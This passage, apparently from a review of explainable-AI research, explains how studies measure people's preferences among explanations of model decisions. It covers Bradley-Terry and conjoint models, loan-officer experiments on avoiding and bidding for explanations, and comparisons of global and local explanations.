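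Adding the same number to every score changes none of the probabilities, so researchers have to choose where zero lies. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to 0, while Barua and colleagues set one explanation type's score to 0. Either way, a score of 0 does not mean that an explanation is worthless, and participants may dislike even the highest-scoring type.

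The model makes a strong assumption about how the pairs fit together. If the rule beats the weights with odds of 2 to 1, and the weights beat the counterfactual with odds of 3 to 1, then the rule must beat the counterfactual with odds of 6 to 1. Real choices never fit exactly, so software looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals, describes a simple procedure. It starts with equal strengths and repeatedly updates each one:

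new s_i = wins of i ÷ sum over rivals j of [n_ij ÷ (s_i + s_j)]

Here n_ij is the number of times participants compared i with j. When the strengths stop changing, the number of wins the model predicts for each type equals the number that type actually had.

### Humans, GPT-4 and a logic-based system

Barua and colleagues used 45 pairs of image groups, such as photographs of bakeries and photographs of apartment buildings. Each explanation was a list of seven words or phrases for what set the first group apart. One list came from people, one from the language model GPT-4, and one from ECII, a system that uses formal logic and Wikipedia's categories to find concepts that fit one group and not the other. The researchers analysed answers from 265 people, who each compared the three lists two at a time for 15 of the 45 pairs of image groups. This gives 3,975 choices for each pair of explanation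 types.

People chose the human lists over ECII's 3,282 times to 693, and over GPT-4's 2,762 times to 1,213. The logarithms of these odds are:

- human over ECII: ln(3282 ÷ 693) ≈ 1.56
- human over GPT-4: ln(2762 ÷ 1213) ≈ 0.82

If ECII has a score of 0, the human lists have a score of 1.56, and GPT-4 is 0.82 below that, at about 0.73. The model predicts that GPT-4 beats ECII 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.73)) ≈ 68% of the time. GPT-4 actually won 2,514 times to 1,461, or 63%, so the model predicts the right winner but overestimates its win rate by 5 percentage points.

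Fitting the model to all three comparisons together spreads this error across them and gives scores of about 1.47 for the human lists and 0.59 for GPT-4. Barua and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of the 45 image pairs and averaged the results, and their scores are higher, at 1.77 and 0.72. The table compares the actual choices with what each set of scores predicts.

| | Actual choices | Scores fitted to all choices together | Paper's average scores |
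|---|---|---|---|
| Human over ECII | 83% | 81% | 85% |
| Human over GPT-4 | 69% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 63% | 64% | 67% |

The paper's scores slightly overstate every lead, because averaging scores is not the same as averaging percentages. They still fairly summarize a typical image pair, but results varied widely between pairs. GPT-4 beat ECII in 31 pairs, lost in 12 and drew in two. GPT-4's lists for supermarkets against restaurants beat even the human ones, 59 to 24, but its lists for hotel rooms against cockpits lost to ECII's, 79 to 11.

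The people who wrote the human lists also had an advantage because they saw the photographs, while GPT-4 and ECII received only labels for the objects in them. An earlier study with the same design found an 87% preference for the human lists over ECII's, so that part of the result is fairly stable. The GPT-4 result comes from a 2023 model and one prompt, and current language models are far more capable.

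### Ties and circular preferences

The basic Bradley-Terry model has no place for "They are identical". When Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked about the LIME-based highlighting, 48 people found the meaning-based version better at explaining, 31 the probability-based version, and nine found them identical. The size of the lead depends on what happens to those nine:

- leaving them out gives 48 out of 79, or 61%
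- counting half a win for each side, as *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* does, gives 52.5 out of 88, or 60%
- counting one full win for each side, as *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) does, gives 57 out of 97, or 59%

The third method gives a tied answer twice the weight of any other. The choice of method hardly matters with nine ties, but it would with 40. Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of the model instead gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the two options are about equally strong. Without a tie option, people who have no preference still have to pick something, and if they pick at random, they pull the result towards 50%.

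A group's preferences can also be circular, even when each person's are consistent. Suppose three applicants rank the explanations from best to worst. The first ranks them rule, weights, counterfactual; the second, weights, counterfactual, rule; and the third, counterfactual, rule, weights. As a group, they prefer the rule to the weights, the weights to the counterfactual and the counterfactual to the rule, each time by two to one. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three types the same score, as if nobody had a preference. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of preferences in infographic design, therefore checks how well the model fits, because a poor fit suggests that people answered at random or that their preferences depend on the context.

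None of the 45 image pairs in the study by Barua and colleagues produced circular preferences, but in three of them the scores ranked two types of explanation in the opposite order from their direct comparison. For dining rooms against kitchens, people narrowly preferred the human list to both ECII (45 to 41) and GPT-4 (44 to 42). GPT-4 still got the highest score because it beat ECII by more, 53 to 33. Every pair of types had the same number of comparisons, and in that case the model always ranks types by total wins. GPT-4 had 95 and the human list had 89. Chance could easily explain such small margins, but a reader who sees only the scores would not know that the top-ranked explanation lost its direct comparison with the second.

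A group ranking may also describe few of the people in the group. Choudhury and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate how hard that person found it to change each feature of a loan application. In their pilot study, credit score came second in one participant's ordering of the five features and last in another's.

### Repeated answers from one person

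To find the best scores, the software multiplies the probabilities of all the answers. This assumes that the answers are independent (*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, 2025), but they rarely are, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

A common approximation shows how much this matters. If each person gives m answers, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

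effective number of answers = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Each participant in the study by Barua and colleagues gave 15 answers on each pair of explanation types. If the correlation among a participant's answers were only 0.1, the 3,975 answers would be equivalent to about 1,660 independent ones. If all the answers were independent, the 5-point gap between the model's prediction and GPT-4's actual share would be about three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. With the correlation, the gap would be about 1.9 standard errors, and chance would be a possible explanation.

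The same problem may affect a result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues. Each of their 88 participants compared the two measures of influence twice, once with the LIME-based method and once with one based on SHAP. The published 95% intervals match a calculation that treats the 176 answers as independent and counts "identical" as not choosing the meaning-based version. The intervals are 50% to 65% for being better at explaining and 56% to 71% for preference. In the worst case, where everyone's second answer repeats the first, there are 88 independent answers, and the intervals widen to about 47% to 68% and 54% to 74%. The result on preference would still hold, but the result on explaining might not, because its interval would include 50%.

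Researchers can avoid the assumption by resampling people instead of answers. They draw 265 participants at random from the original 265, allowing repeats, keep all the answers of each person drawn, and fit the model again. They repeat this a few thousand times and use the spread of each score to estimate its uncertainty.

### Four image explanations ranked by 20 students

Rankings raise the same difficulty. Rashid and colleagues compared four methods for colouring the parts of a photograph that mattered most to an image classifier. Their own method, ShapBPT, calculates SHAP values for regions that follow the shapes in the picture. The others were a SHAP method that divides the picture into rectangles, LIME, and GradCAM, which uses signals from inside the neural network. Twenty graduate students, who knew machine learning but were not experts in explanation methods, each ranked the four results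 for four photographs without knowing which method had produced which result, giving 80 rankings.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP with rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

If the students had no preferences, every method would have a mean rank of about 2.5. The Friedman test measures how far the mean ranks of k methods in n rankings depart from that:

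χ² = 12n ÷ (k(k + 1)) × sum of (mean rank − (k + 1) ÷ 2)²

Rashid and colleagues describe the 80 rankings as independent and report a χ² of 19.56 (p = 0.0002). But the mean ranks in the table give a χ² of about 51 for 80 independent rankings and about 13 for 20. The published value fits an analysis that averages each student's ranks over the four photographs, converts those averages into one ranking per student, and tests the resulting 20 rankings. That analysis would be better because it counts each student once.

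The Friedman test shows only that some methods differ. To find out which, the researchers used the Nemenyi test, which compares the methods in pairs and corrects for the number of comparisons. ShapBPT clearly beat the SHAP method with rectangles (p = 0.00008). Its leads over GradCAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not significant at the 5% level, although it came first in half of the rankings and LIME in only a tenth. Twenty students were too few to settle those two comparisons. Four photographs are also a small sample, and the results of Barua and colleagues show how much the winner can depend on the pictures.

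## How can a study measure what people value in an explanation, and how much?

Suppose most applicants choose the list of local weights over the counterfactual. They may like lists, or they may like an explanation that covers three features instead of one. A Bradley-Terry score can't separate these reasons because it applies to the explanation as a whole. To separate them, researchers can use choice-based conjoint analysis. They build explanations that differ in several properties at once, ask people to choose between pairs of them, and estimate from the choices how much each property contributed. This estimate is called the property's part-worth.

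Market researchers have used conjoint analysis since the 1970s to find out what makes people choose a product. *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* (2024) used it to ask people to choose between versions of a hypothetical screening that differed in provider, cost and waiting time. Participants don't rate how much they care about cost or waiting, so it is harder for them to give whatever answer sounds best.

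### Twelve explanations from three properties

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, treated explanations as the products. They varied three properties:

- Format: a counterfactual, a one-sided importance list or a two-sided importance list. Both lists are local feature-weight explanations. A one-sided list names only the features that pushed towards the decision, while a two-sided list also names those that pushed against it.
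- Number of features: three or six.
- Specificity: specific or general features. For adverts, a specific feature was a single website, such as basketballnews.com, and a general one was a category, such as sports websites.

These make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible explanations. Each question described a decision about a fictional person and offered two explanations of it, a counterfactual and an importance list. The two always differed in the number of features, three or six, and in whether those features were specific or general. In one question, a woman called Vero had seen a fashion advert, and respondents chose between a counterfactual with three categories of website and a one-sided list of six individual websites.

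Ramon and colleagues recruited US residents for both studies through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. In the first study, 216 people answered six questions about adverts and six about refused loans. In the second, 960 people each answered six questions about one of four decisions, which were to grant or refuse a loan for a laptop or a house.

### From choices to part-worths

In the standard model, which *ConjointNet* (2025) sets out, the value of an option is the sum of its part-worths. For these explanations,

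value = part-worth of format + part-worth of number of features + part-worth of specificity

This sum replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the logarithm of the odds that someone chooses explanation A over B is the value of A minus the value of B. Once a zero point is set, Bradley-Terry would need 11 scores for the 12 explanations. The conjoint model needs only four numbers, two for the three formats and one for each of the other two properties. The part-worths within each property add up to zero, so the last one follows from the rest.

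Because the explanations in every pair differed in all three properties, researchers have to compare questions to tell which property mattered. Suppose that 40% of people choose a list with three general features over a counterfactual with six specific ones. In another question, 70% choose a list with six general features over a counterfactual with three specific ones. The two questions differ only in which explanation has six features and which has three. The log odds of choosing the list rise from −0.41 to 0.85, a change of 1.25. Half of that comes from adding three features to the list and half from removing three from the counterfactual, so having six features instead of three is worth about 0.63. The part-worths are therefore about +0.31 for six features and −0.31 for three.

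People differ in what they value, so Ramon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayes model, which gives each respondent their own part-worths and assumes that these follow a bell-shaped distribution around a group average. Six answers provide little information about one person. Someone who chose the list all six times might like lists slightly or enormously, and if a model were fitted to that person alone, nothing would limit how large the part-worth for lists could be. The hierarchical model estimates the group and the individuals together, so it pulls each person's estimates towards the average, most strongly where that person's answers are least informative. It also accounts for the tendency of one person's answers to be similar, which the basic Bradley-Terry model ignores.

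The software draws many sets of part-worths that are plausible given the answers, instead of calculating a single solution. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimates are. Ramon and colleagues made 20,000 draws and used the last 5,000. They called a difference significant if the middle 95% of its draws lay entirely on one side of zero.

### A worked example with adverts

These are the average part-worths for explanations of adverts:

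| Property | Option | Part-worth |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One-sided importance list | 0.765 |
| | Two-sided importance list | −0.328 |
| | Counterfactual | −0.437 |
| Number of features | Six | 0.324 |
| | Three | −0.324 |
| Specificity | General (categories of website) | 0.174 |
| | Specific (individual websites) | −0.174 |

The best of the 12 explanations is a one-sided list with six general features, and the worst is a counterfactual with three specific ones:

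- list: 0.765 + 0.324 + 0.174 = 1.263
- counterfactual: −0.437 − 0.324 − 0.174 = −0.935

The difference is 2.198, and exp(2.198) is about 9, so the odds are about 9 to 1. A person with average part-worths would therefore choose the list about 90% of the time.

The 90% figure is for the average person. The more people vary, the further the overall share who would choose the list falls below it. For example, if the difference is 4.2 for one person and 0.2 for another, it averages 2.2, but they would choose the list 99% and 55% of the time, or 77% on average.

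Part-worths also show how people trade one attribute of an explanation against another. A counterfactual with six general features has a value of 0.061, and a one-sided list with three specific features has a value of 0.267. The average person would choose the list over the counterfactual 55% of the time, so the extra features and more general wording make up for most of the counterfactual's disadvantage.

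Researchers often summarise such results by calculating each property's relative importance, which is the gap between its best and worst options divided by the sum of the gaps for all properties. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of choice experiments, uses this measure. For adverts, the relative importance of format is 55%, number of features 29% and specificity 16%. For the refused loans in the first study, format is 13%, number of features 50% and specificity 37%.

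However, these percentages depend on which options the researchers offered, because a narrow range can make a property look unimportant. If they had compared one feature with 20, the number of features might have mattered far more. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a study that varied an AI system's accuracy between 60% and 100%, but its diagnosis time only between 0 and 30 minutes.

### Refused and granted loans

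The table below converts the published part-worths into probabilities for the average person. Each column compares two options with the other properties equal, so 50% means no preference.

| Decision | One-sided list over counterfactual | Two-sided list over counterfactual | Six features over three | Specific features over general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | 77% | 53% | 66% | 41% |
| Refused loan, first study | 46% | 44% | 72% | 66% |
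| Refused laptop loan | 55% | 57% | 52% | 73% |
| Refused mortgage | 49% | 49% | 64% | 79% |
| Granted laptop loan | 72% | 86% | 68% | 73% |
| Granted mortgage | 80% | 83% | 67% | 72% |

People clearly preferred both kinds of list to the counterfactual when the lender granted the loan, but no difference between formats was significant when it refused. Ramon and colleagues had predicted that counterfactuals would do better after refusals. They argue that people would rather think about how something came about than how it might not have, but that a refusal reverses this because the counterfactual then describes how to get the loan. After an approval, it describes how the applicant could have been refused, which is of little use to them.

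Refusal removed the counterfactual's disadvantage but did not give it a clear lead, so the results do not show that refused applicants want counterfactuals. In the advert case, people preferred the one-sided list, but the average person would choose a two-sided list over a counterfactual only 53% of the time, so they did not favour importance lists in general.

People preferred explanations with six features to those with three in every situation except the refused laptop loan, where the difference was not significant. This contradicts the common assumption that shorter explanations are better, although the study can't show where the preference for more detail stops. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) found a similar preference in semi-factuals, which state that a decision would have stayed the same even if some feature had been different. When people chose the more useful of two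 semi-factuals about loans, they picked the one that also named a supporting feature 69% of the time for granted loans and 80% for refused ones.

People preferred general features for adverts but consistently preferred specific ones for loans, and the preference for specific features was stronger among those who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Ramon and colleagues suggest that people think in general terms early in a purchase, when they see an advert, and in detail later, when they have already applied for a loan. In the second study, people preferred specific features whether the lender granted or refused the loan and whether it was large or small, which rules out outcome and loan size as reasons for the contrast. But adverts and loans differ in many other ways. For example, an explanation of an advert that lists the exact websites someone has visited may feel intrusive.

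### Limits of the conjoint study

Respondents were asked to choose as if they were someone else. The question about the fashion advert began "If you were Vero", and no respondent had a real loan at stake. Ramon and colleagues expected respondents' own preferences to influence their answers, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, but they also cite evidence that people sometimes decide differently for others than for themselves. A refused applicant who needs the money may care much more about how to get it than someone imagining the refusal.

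Every pair contained one counterfactual and one importance list, so nobody compared a one-sided list directly with a two-sided one. The advert part-worths imply that the average person would choose the one-sided list over the two-sided one 75% of the time, but this estimate is based on how often people chose each list over a counterfactual.

The model also treats the effect of each property as independent of the others. But people might welcome six features in a list and be discouraged by six in a counterfactual, where they could mean six things to change. An analysis can include such interactions, but six questions provide little data for estimating them in addition to the four estimates already needed.

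Everyone in the same condition answered the same six questions, each about a different fictional case. If the features in one case happened to be unconvincing, that would distort the part-worths, and recruiting more respondents would not fix it. Barua and colleagues' image comparisons suggest that this is a real risk, because the winner changed from one pair of photographs to the next.

The format part-worths don't measure the effect of format alone either because, as Ramon and colleagues point out, counterfactuals and importance lists also differ in their use of graphics, text, numerical weights and double negatives. The study tested neither rules nor global explanations, so the results can't show whether people prefer rules to weights or global explanations to local ones.

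The bank could use this method to address both questions by treating scope (global or local) and form (rules or weights) as separate properties and showing applicants all four combinations. It would then get separate part-worths for scope and form. It would also need to estimate an interaction between them, in case people like rules only when they describe the whole model.

### A choice experiment on medical AI labels

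Researchers in health care usually call this method a discrete choice experiment. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) used it to study labels for a hypothetical smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each of the 340 US patients compared 16 pairs of labels that differed in eight elements. For each pair, they said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

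The four most influential elements, in percentage points added to the chance that patients chose a device, were:

| Element | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval stated | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by the patient's health care provider stated | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care stated | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Regulatory approval ranked first for trust but fourth for use, where oversight by the patient's health care provider ranked first. Whether the maker looked for safety problems in advance or dealt with them afterwards had no significant effect on trust or use.

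Patients also rated four labels one at a time. Stating the benefit over usual care then had no significant effect on their trust in the device or their intention to use it. People may notice the benefit mainly when they can compare it with another label that leaves it out, much as Hsee's participants noticed different things about the dinnerware when they saw both sets. The analysis may also have understated the effect, because it adjusted for how credible patients found the label, and stating the benefit made the label more credible.

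None of the eight elements explains how the app decides that a heartbeat is irregular. The experiment therefore measures what patients want to know about a device, which may matter more to them than the explanation of a single alert. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 28 choice experiments on health care AI, some of which did vary explainability. Explainability was the most important property in one study and the least important in another. Effectiveness ranked first most often, in 17 of 30 applications.

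### Who opens an explanation?

All 28 experiments in that review used hypothetical choices. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that such experiments can predict more than 93% of choices, but none of the 28 tested its own predictions against what people did. Researchers can instead study revealed preference by observing behaviour, such as whether people open an optional explanation or pay for one.

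In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on real loans of $10,000. Rand's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026) reports 2,512 participants. Each participant saw two unemployed borrowers. An AI system estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. The loans were real because the lender would act on any response the researchers drew at random, according to Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025).

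Chan varied what participants stood to gain. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the other received $1.00 if the borrower repaid, which aligned their incentives with the lender's. Some participants could choose whether to see the AI's predictions, and most could choose whether to see an explanation of them, both free of charge.

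The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% chose to see the predictions but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. The two figures come from somewhat different groups, because the registered plan gave only about a quarter of participants a choice about the predictions. Still, the gap is large, and more than half of the participants turned down a free explanation in a decision about real money.

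Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the predictions, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference in avoidance was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness.

Chan tested whether the two bonus groups differed because an explanation could reveal that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender against the borrower, rather than because people with money at stake found explanations less useful. Participants who learned this would have to choose between their bonus and their conscience. In one condition, participants saw whether borrowers' phone numbers were odd or even instead of their race and gender, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

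Participants had good reason to expect that the explanation would make the decision harder. When it showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, the share who overrode the AI and treated the borrowers equally rose by 7.4 percentage points, or about 40%. So the people who avoided explanations may have understood their value well, and avoided them because the explanations could change what they felt obliged to do.

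This makes it harder to infer what people really want from their behaviour. Participants were more or less likely to read the same explanation depending on whether their bonus was tied to repayment and what they feared they would find. Chan's participants were also making decisions about other people. The refused applicant in the bank's example has no bonus to protect and would probably be glad to find evidence of discrimination.

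### What would people pay?

Chan ran another experiment to measure how much people value an explanation, using willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would buy it. Counting who opens an explanation does not show this, because someone who is mildly curious and someone who badly needs the information each count as one reader.

Asking people for that price gives them an incentive to understate it. Someone who values an explanation at 30 cents might offer 10 in the hope of paying less. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, published in 1964, removes this incentive because a participant's bid affects whether they buy but not the price they pay. The participant bids the most they would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant buys at the drawn price. Otherwise, there is no sale.

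Suppose the computer draws a price between 0 and 100 cents, all equally likely, and the explanation is worth 30 cents to the participant. A bid of 50 could mean paying 40 cents for something worth 30. A bid of 10 could mean missing the chance to buy it for 20. The average gains are:

- bid 10 cents: 2.5 cents
- bid 30 cents: 4.5 cents
- bid 50 cents: 2.5 cents

Participants gain the most on average by bidding honestly, but the method only works if they understand this. Even then, it measures what they believe the explanation is worth to them, and they may be wrong.

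Chan's *Value of AI Explanations* (2025) is the registered plan for this experiment, with a target of 1,000 participants. Participants predicted whether a real past applicant had repaid a loan, and earned a bonus if they were right. An AI had labelled the applicant a high risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main feature behind the label.

Some participants would bid for an explanation shown before they make their prediction, and others for one shown afterwards, when it could no longer help them win the bonus. Bids for the later explanation would therefore measure curiosity, and higher bids for the earlier one would show that people also expected it to be useful. Few studies of preference separate these two motives.

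All participants bid twice. Before the second bid, they received a private note explaining that the applicant's two-year employment gap was due to an accredited training programme. The AI was trained on cases in which a gap usually meant that someone had lost their job, so its assessment of this applicant might have been wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows that the note makes the explanation more useful. Suppose a correct prediction earns $1, and there is a 50% chance that the label is mainly due to the employment gap. In the case without the note, 80% of applicants with this label default, whatever the reason for the label. A participant should therefore predict a default and will be right 80% of the time. The explanation would not change this prediction, so it would only satisfy the participant's curiosity.

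With the note, the reason for the label matters. Suppose that when the label is due to the gap, it is misleading and 80% of applicants repay, but when it is due to something else, 80% still default. A participant who doesn't know which case applies will be right only half the time. One who buys the explanation can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and will be right 80% of the time. The explanation is worth an extra 30% chance of $1, or 30 cents.

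Bids fell by 25.6% after the note, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, when they should have risen. In the invented example, this would be like cutting a bid from 20 cents to 15 when the explanation had become worth 30. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only among participants who had gone through the two cases in a short tutorial.

Chan concludes that people failed to reason through what they would do with each possible explanation. They may have felt that the note had already told them enough. Everyone bid first without the note, so tiredness or fading curiosity could also have lowered the second bid. But participants who received the tutorial also bid in that order, and they raised their second bids, so order alone can't explain the result. The tutorial may have worked partly by hinting that the explanation was worth buying.

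A low bid can therefore come from someone who would like and benefit from the explanation but hasn't worked out how it would help. If few of the bank's customers open their explanations, the bank should check whether they know what the explanations are for before concluding that they don't want them.

Chan's experiments measure demand for an explanation, but not preferences between types, such as a rule and a list of weights. The loan officers in the main experiment received different versions, including SHAP explanations with and without race and gender, but they could only choose whether to open an explanation. In the second experiment, they bid for a single line of text.

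The bank could adapt the bidding method to compare types of explanation. It could give half of its participants the rule and the other half the weights, and ask each person how much they would pay to swap. If people with the rule bid more than people with the weights, participants value the weights more. The bank should ask both groups, because people may want to keep whatever they already have.

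## Do people prefer global or local explanations?

A bank can explain a refused loan locally, by giving the reasons for that applicant's refusal, or globally, by setting out how it decides every application. Few experiments have compared the two, and their conclusions conflict. In 2023, Sivaprasad and colleagues concluded that most people prefer global explanations of a medical model. In 2025, nine legal experts compared explanations of a refused loan and preferred the local ones. But the global explanation in the medical study also told readers which rule applied to the patient, while the one in the loan study did not mention the applicant.

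### One patient's rule or the whole list

Sivaprasad and colleagues built small decision trees that predict whether a patient will develop coronary heart disease within ten years. Their local explanation gives only the rule that applies to the patient. In one example, Mr Bender is at high risk because his body mass index is unhealthy and he drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even though he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. The global explanation lists all four rules that lead to a high-risk prediction and adds that Mr Bender meets rule 4.

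The researchers recruited 50 people online and excluded one who rushed. The other 49 each went through five scenarios, with a different explanation in each: a SHAP list, a local rule and a global list from easy trees, and a local rule and a global list from hard trees. The hard trees were larger, and their explanations involved facts that seemed to contradict the prediction, such as a healthy weight in a high-risk patient.

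In each scenario, participants read the patient's details and ticked the features they expected the AI to use. They then saw the prediction and its explanation, ticked the features again, and rated their agreement with three statements:

- Completeness: "This explanation helps me completely understand why the AI system made the prediction"
- Understandability: with the explanation to go on, "I understand how the model would behave for another patient"
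- Wordiness: "This explanation is long and uses more words than required"

The table shows average ratings from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). The last row shows the share of features that participants wrongly ticked or left out after reading the explanation.

| | SHAP list | Local rule, easy | Global list, easy | Local rule, hard | Global list, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
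| Understandability | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Wordiness | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Feature errors | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

One step on the five-point scale equals 0.25. People rated the global lists as more understandable than the local explanations, by a twenty-fifth of a step for the easy trees and about a quarter of a step for the hard ones. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.85 and p = 0.42), nor were the differences in completeness. But people found the global lists much wordier.

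People rated the local rules almost as highly as the global list on understandability, which is surprising because the statement they responded to was about another patient. The global list covers every high-risk patient, while Mr Bender's rule gives no information about someone who doesn't meet its conditions. People may have overestimated how much they had learned about the model from one rule, or they may have read the statement as a general question about clarity.

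### Did most participants prefer the global list?

The averages show no clear preference, so the claim that a majority preferred global explanations comes from a second analysis. Sivaprasad and colleagues used clustering to sort participants with similar ratings and error scores into three groups. The group of 11 rated the local rules highest, the group of 22 rated the global lists highest, and the group of 16 also favoured the global lists but criticised their wording. The last two groups make up 38 of the 49 participants, or 78%.

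However, the researchers say the ratings of the group of 22 depended least on the type of explanation. Without that group, 16 people favoured global explanations and 11 favoured local ones, a split that could easily arise by chance. When the researchers tested the difference within each group, only the 11 people who favoured local rules had a preference that passed the strictest threshold (p ≤ 0.001).

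Even that result is weaker than it looks, because the program had already used the ratings to form the groups. Suppose 48 people have no real preference, so their ratings of the two explanations differ only by chance. The 24 whose ratings happen to lean towards the global list would favour it by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and a significance test on those 24 would give a p-value far below 0.001. The clusters might still reflect real differences between people, but the researchers would need to find the same groups in new data to show that.

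Participants also never saw a local and a global explanation of the same prediction side by side, and nobody asked them to choose between the two, so a higher rating doesn't show which one they would pick. Each scenario involved a different patient, and the local and global versions came from different trees, so an unusual patient could have shifted the ratings for one version.

The biggest difficulty is that the global version included the patient's own rule, so the study compared a local explanation with a combined local and global one. People who rated the combined version higher may have liked seeing the whole list, or seeing where the patient fitted into it. A list of rules without the sentence about Mr Bender might have been rated much lower.

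### Were the global lists harder to understand?

The feature errors seem to be clear evidence against the global lists. Participants chose from 11 features, so the error rates for the easy trees amount to about two mistakes per person with the global list and less than one with the local rule. For the hard trees, they amount to about three mistakes with the global list and about one and a half with the local rule.

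But the researchers scored the two versions differently. The correct answer for a local rule was the features in that rule, while for a global list it was every feature in the tree, so people had more to remember and could leave more out. Omissions made up 85 of the 102 mistakes with the global lists for the easy tree and 139 of the 161 for the hard one.

Judging by the published error counts, there were four features to miss with the easy local rule, seven with the easy global list, five with the hard local rule and seven with the hard global list. Dividing the omissions by the number of opportunities gives a fairer comparison:

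| | Local rule | Global list |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trees | 16% missed | 25% missed |
| Hard trees | 27% missed | 41% missed |

People still missed more with the global lists, but about one and a half times as often instead of more than twice.

The wording of the task may explain some of the remaining gap. Participants had to tick the features that influenced the prediction for this patient. Someone who applied the global list to Mr Bender and ticked only the features in rule 4 would have answered correctly, but would have been scored as missing the features in the other rules. In the easy global scenario, 37 of the 49 participants left out HDL cholesterol, one of several cholesterol measures. Sivaprasad and colleagues attribute such mistakes to inattention or unfamiliar medical terms, but some participants may have answered the question as worded.

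The errors therefore don't show that people understood the model less well after reading the global list. A fairer test would have people read descriptions of new patients and say what the model would predict for each, which is also what the understandability statement was about.

### Explaining one decision

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine specialists in European data protection law to act as a bank's legal consultant and assess explanations that the bank would send to refused customers. Each specialist saw a global SHAP chart, then two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one giving the reason for the refusal and the other what would reverse it. They assessed each type twice, for a customer the model had rightly classed as high-risk and for one it had wrongly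 classed as high-risk.

When State and colleagues asked the experts whether they preferred any of the explanations, they agreed on the local ones, which they found clearer and more intuitive. They considered the global chart uninformative because it left out the customer's own circumstances. One pointed out that the chart would not help anyone argue that a particular customer was creditworthy. This matters legally because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain automated decisions, and a customer contesting a refusal needs to know what it was based on.

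Nine people are too few to estimate how common the preference is, and the experts always saw the global chart first, when they had the least practice. The local explanations also came in several forms, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scope from the effect of form. The two SHAP charts give the best comparison. Some experts found the global one did not help them understand the decision at all, while most found the local one at least somewhat helpful, though they still had questions.

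Most of the experts found all the explanations, including the local ones, hard to understand and incomplete, and doubted that an average customer could use them. The experts were split on whether the local SHAP chart would help a customer contest the decision, and several asked for plain text instead of a plot.

*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found that health professionals also focus more on local than on global explanations. They want to know which features led to a result, how certain it is and what happened in similar cases. The review draws on studies of what professionals look for in medical AI, so it doesn't show which explanation they would pick in a direct comparison.

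### Judging whether a model is fair

A local explanation can also reveal a problem that looks minor in a global one. Suppose the bank's model gave race a small weight. A global list would show that race counts for little compared with income and debts. But even a small weight can decide the outcome for an applicant just below the cut-off. In that case, a counterfactual would show that the bank would have approved the applicant if they had been of another race.

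In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested this with a model that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They trained it on data from Broward County, Florida, which journalists had already examined for racial bias. In some cases near the model's cut-off, changing only the defendant's race changed the prediction. The researchers trained a second version on data they had processed to reduce the bias.

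The study used the four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues had tested on invented cases, but generated them automatically from a real model. The feature weights and group statistics were global explanations, and the counterfactuals and similar past cases were local ones. Each of 160 online workers saw one style of explanation for six defendants, two of whom would have received a different prediction if their race had been different. For each defendant, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

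People rated the predictions that depended on race as less fair, and the drop was larger with local explanations. The clearest difference was between the counterfactual and the global list of weights (p = 0.02). Two other local-global comparisons showed the same pattern but were not significant at the 5% level (both p = 0.07). The counterfactual lowered fairness ratings mainly among people who already thought it was wrong to use race, rather than among the third or so of participants who thought it was fair or were neutral.

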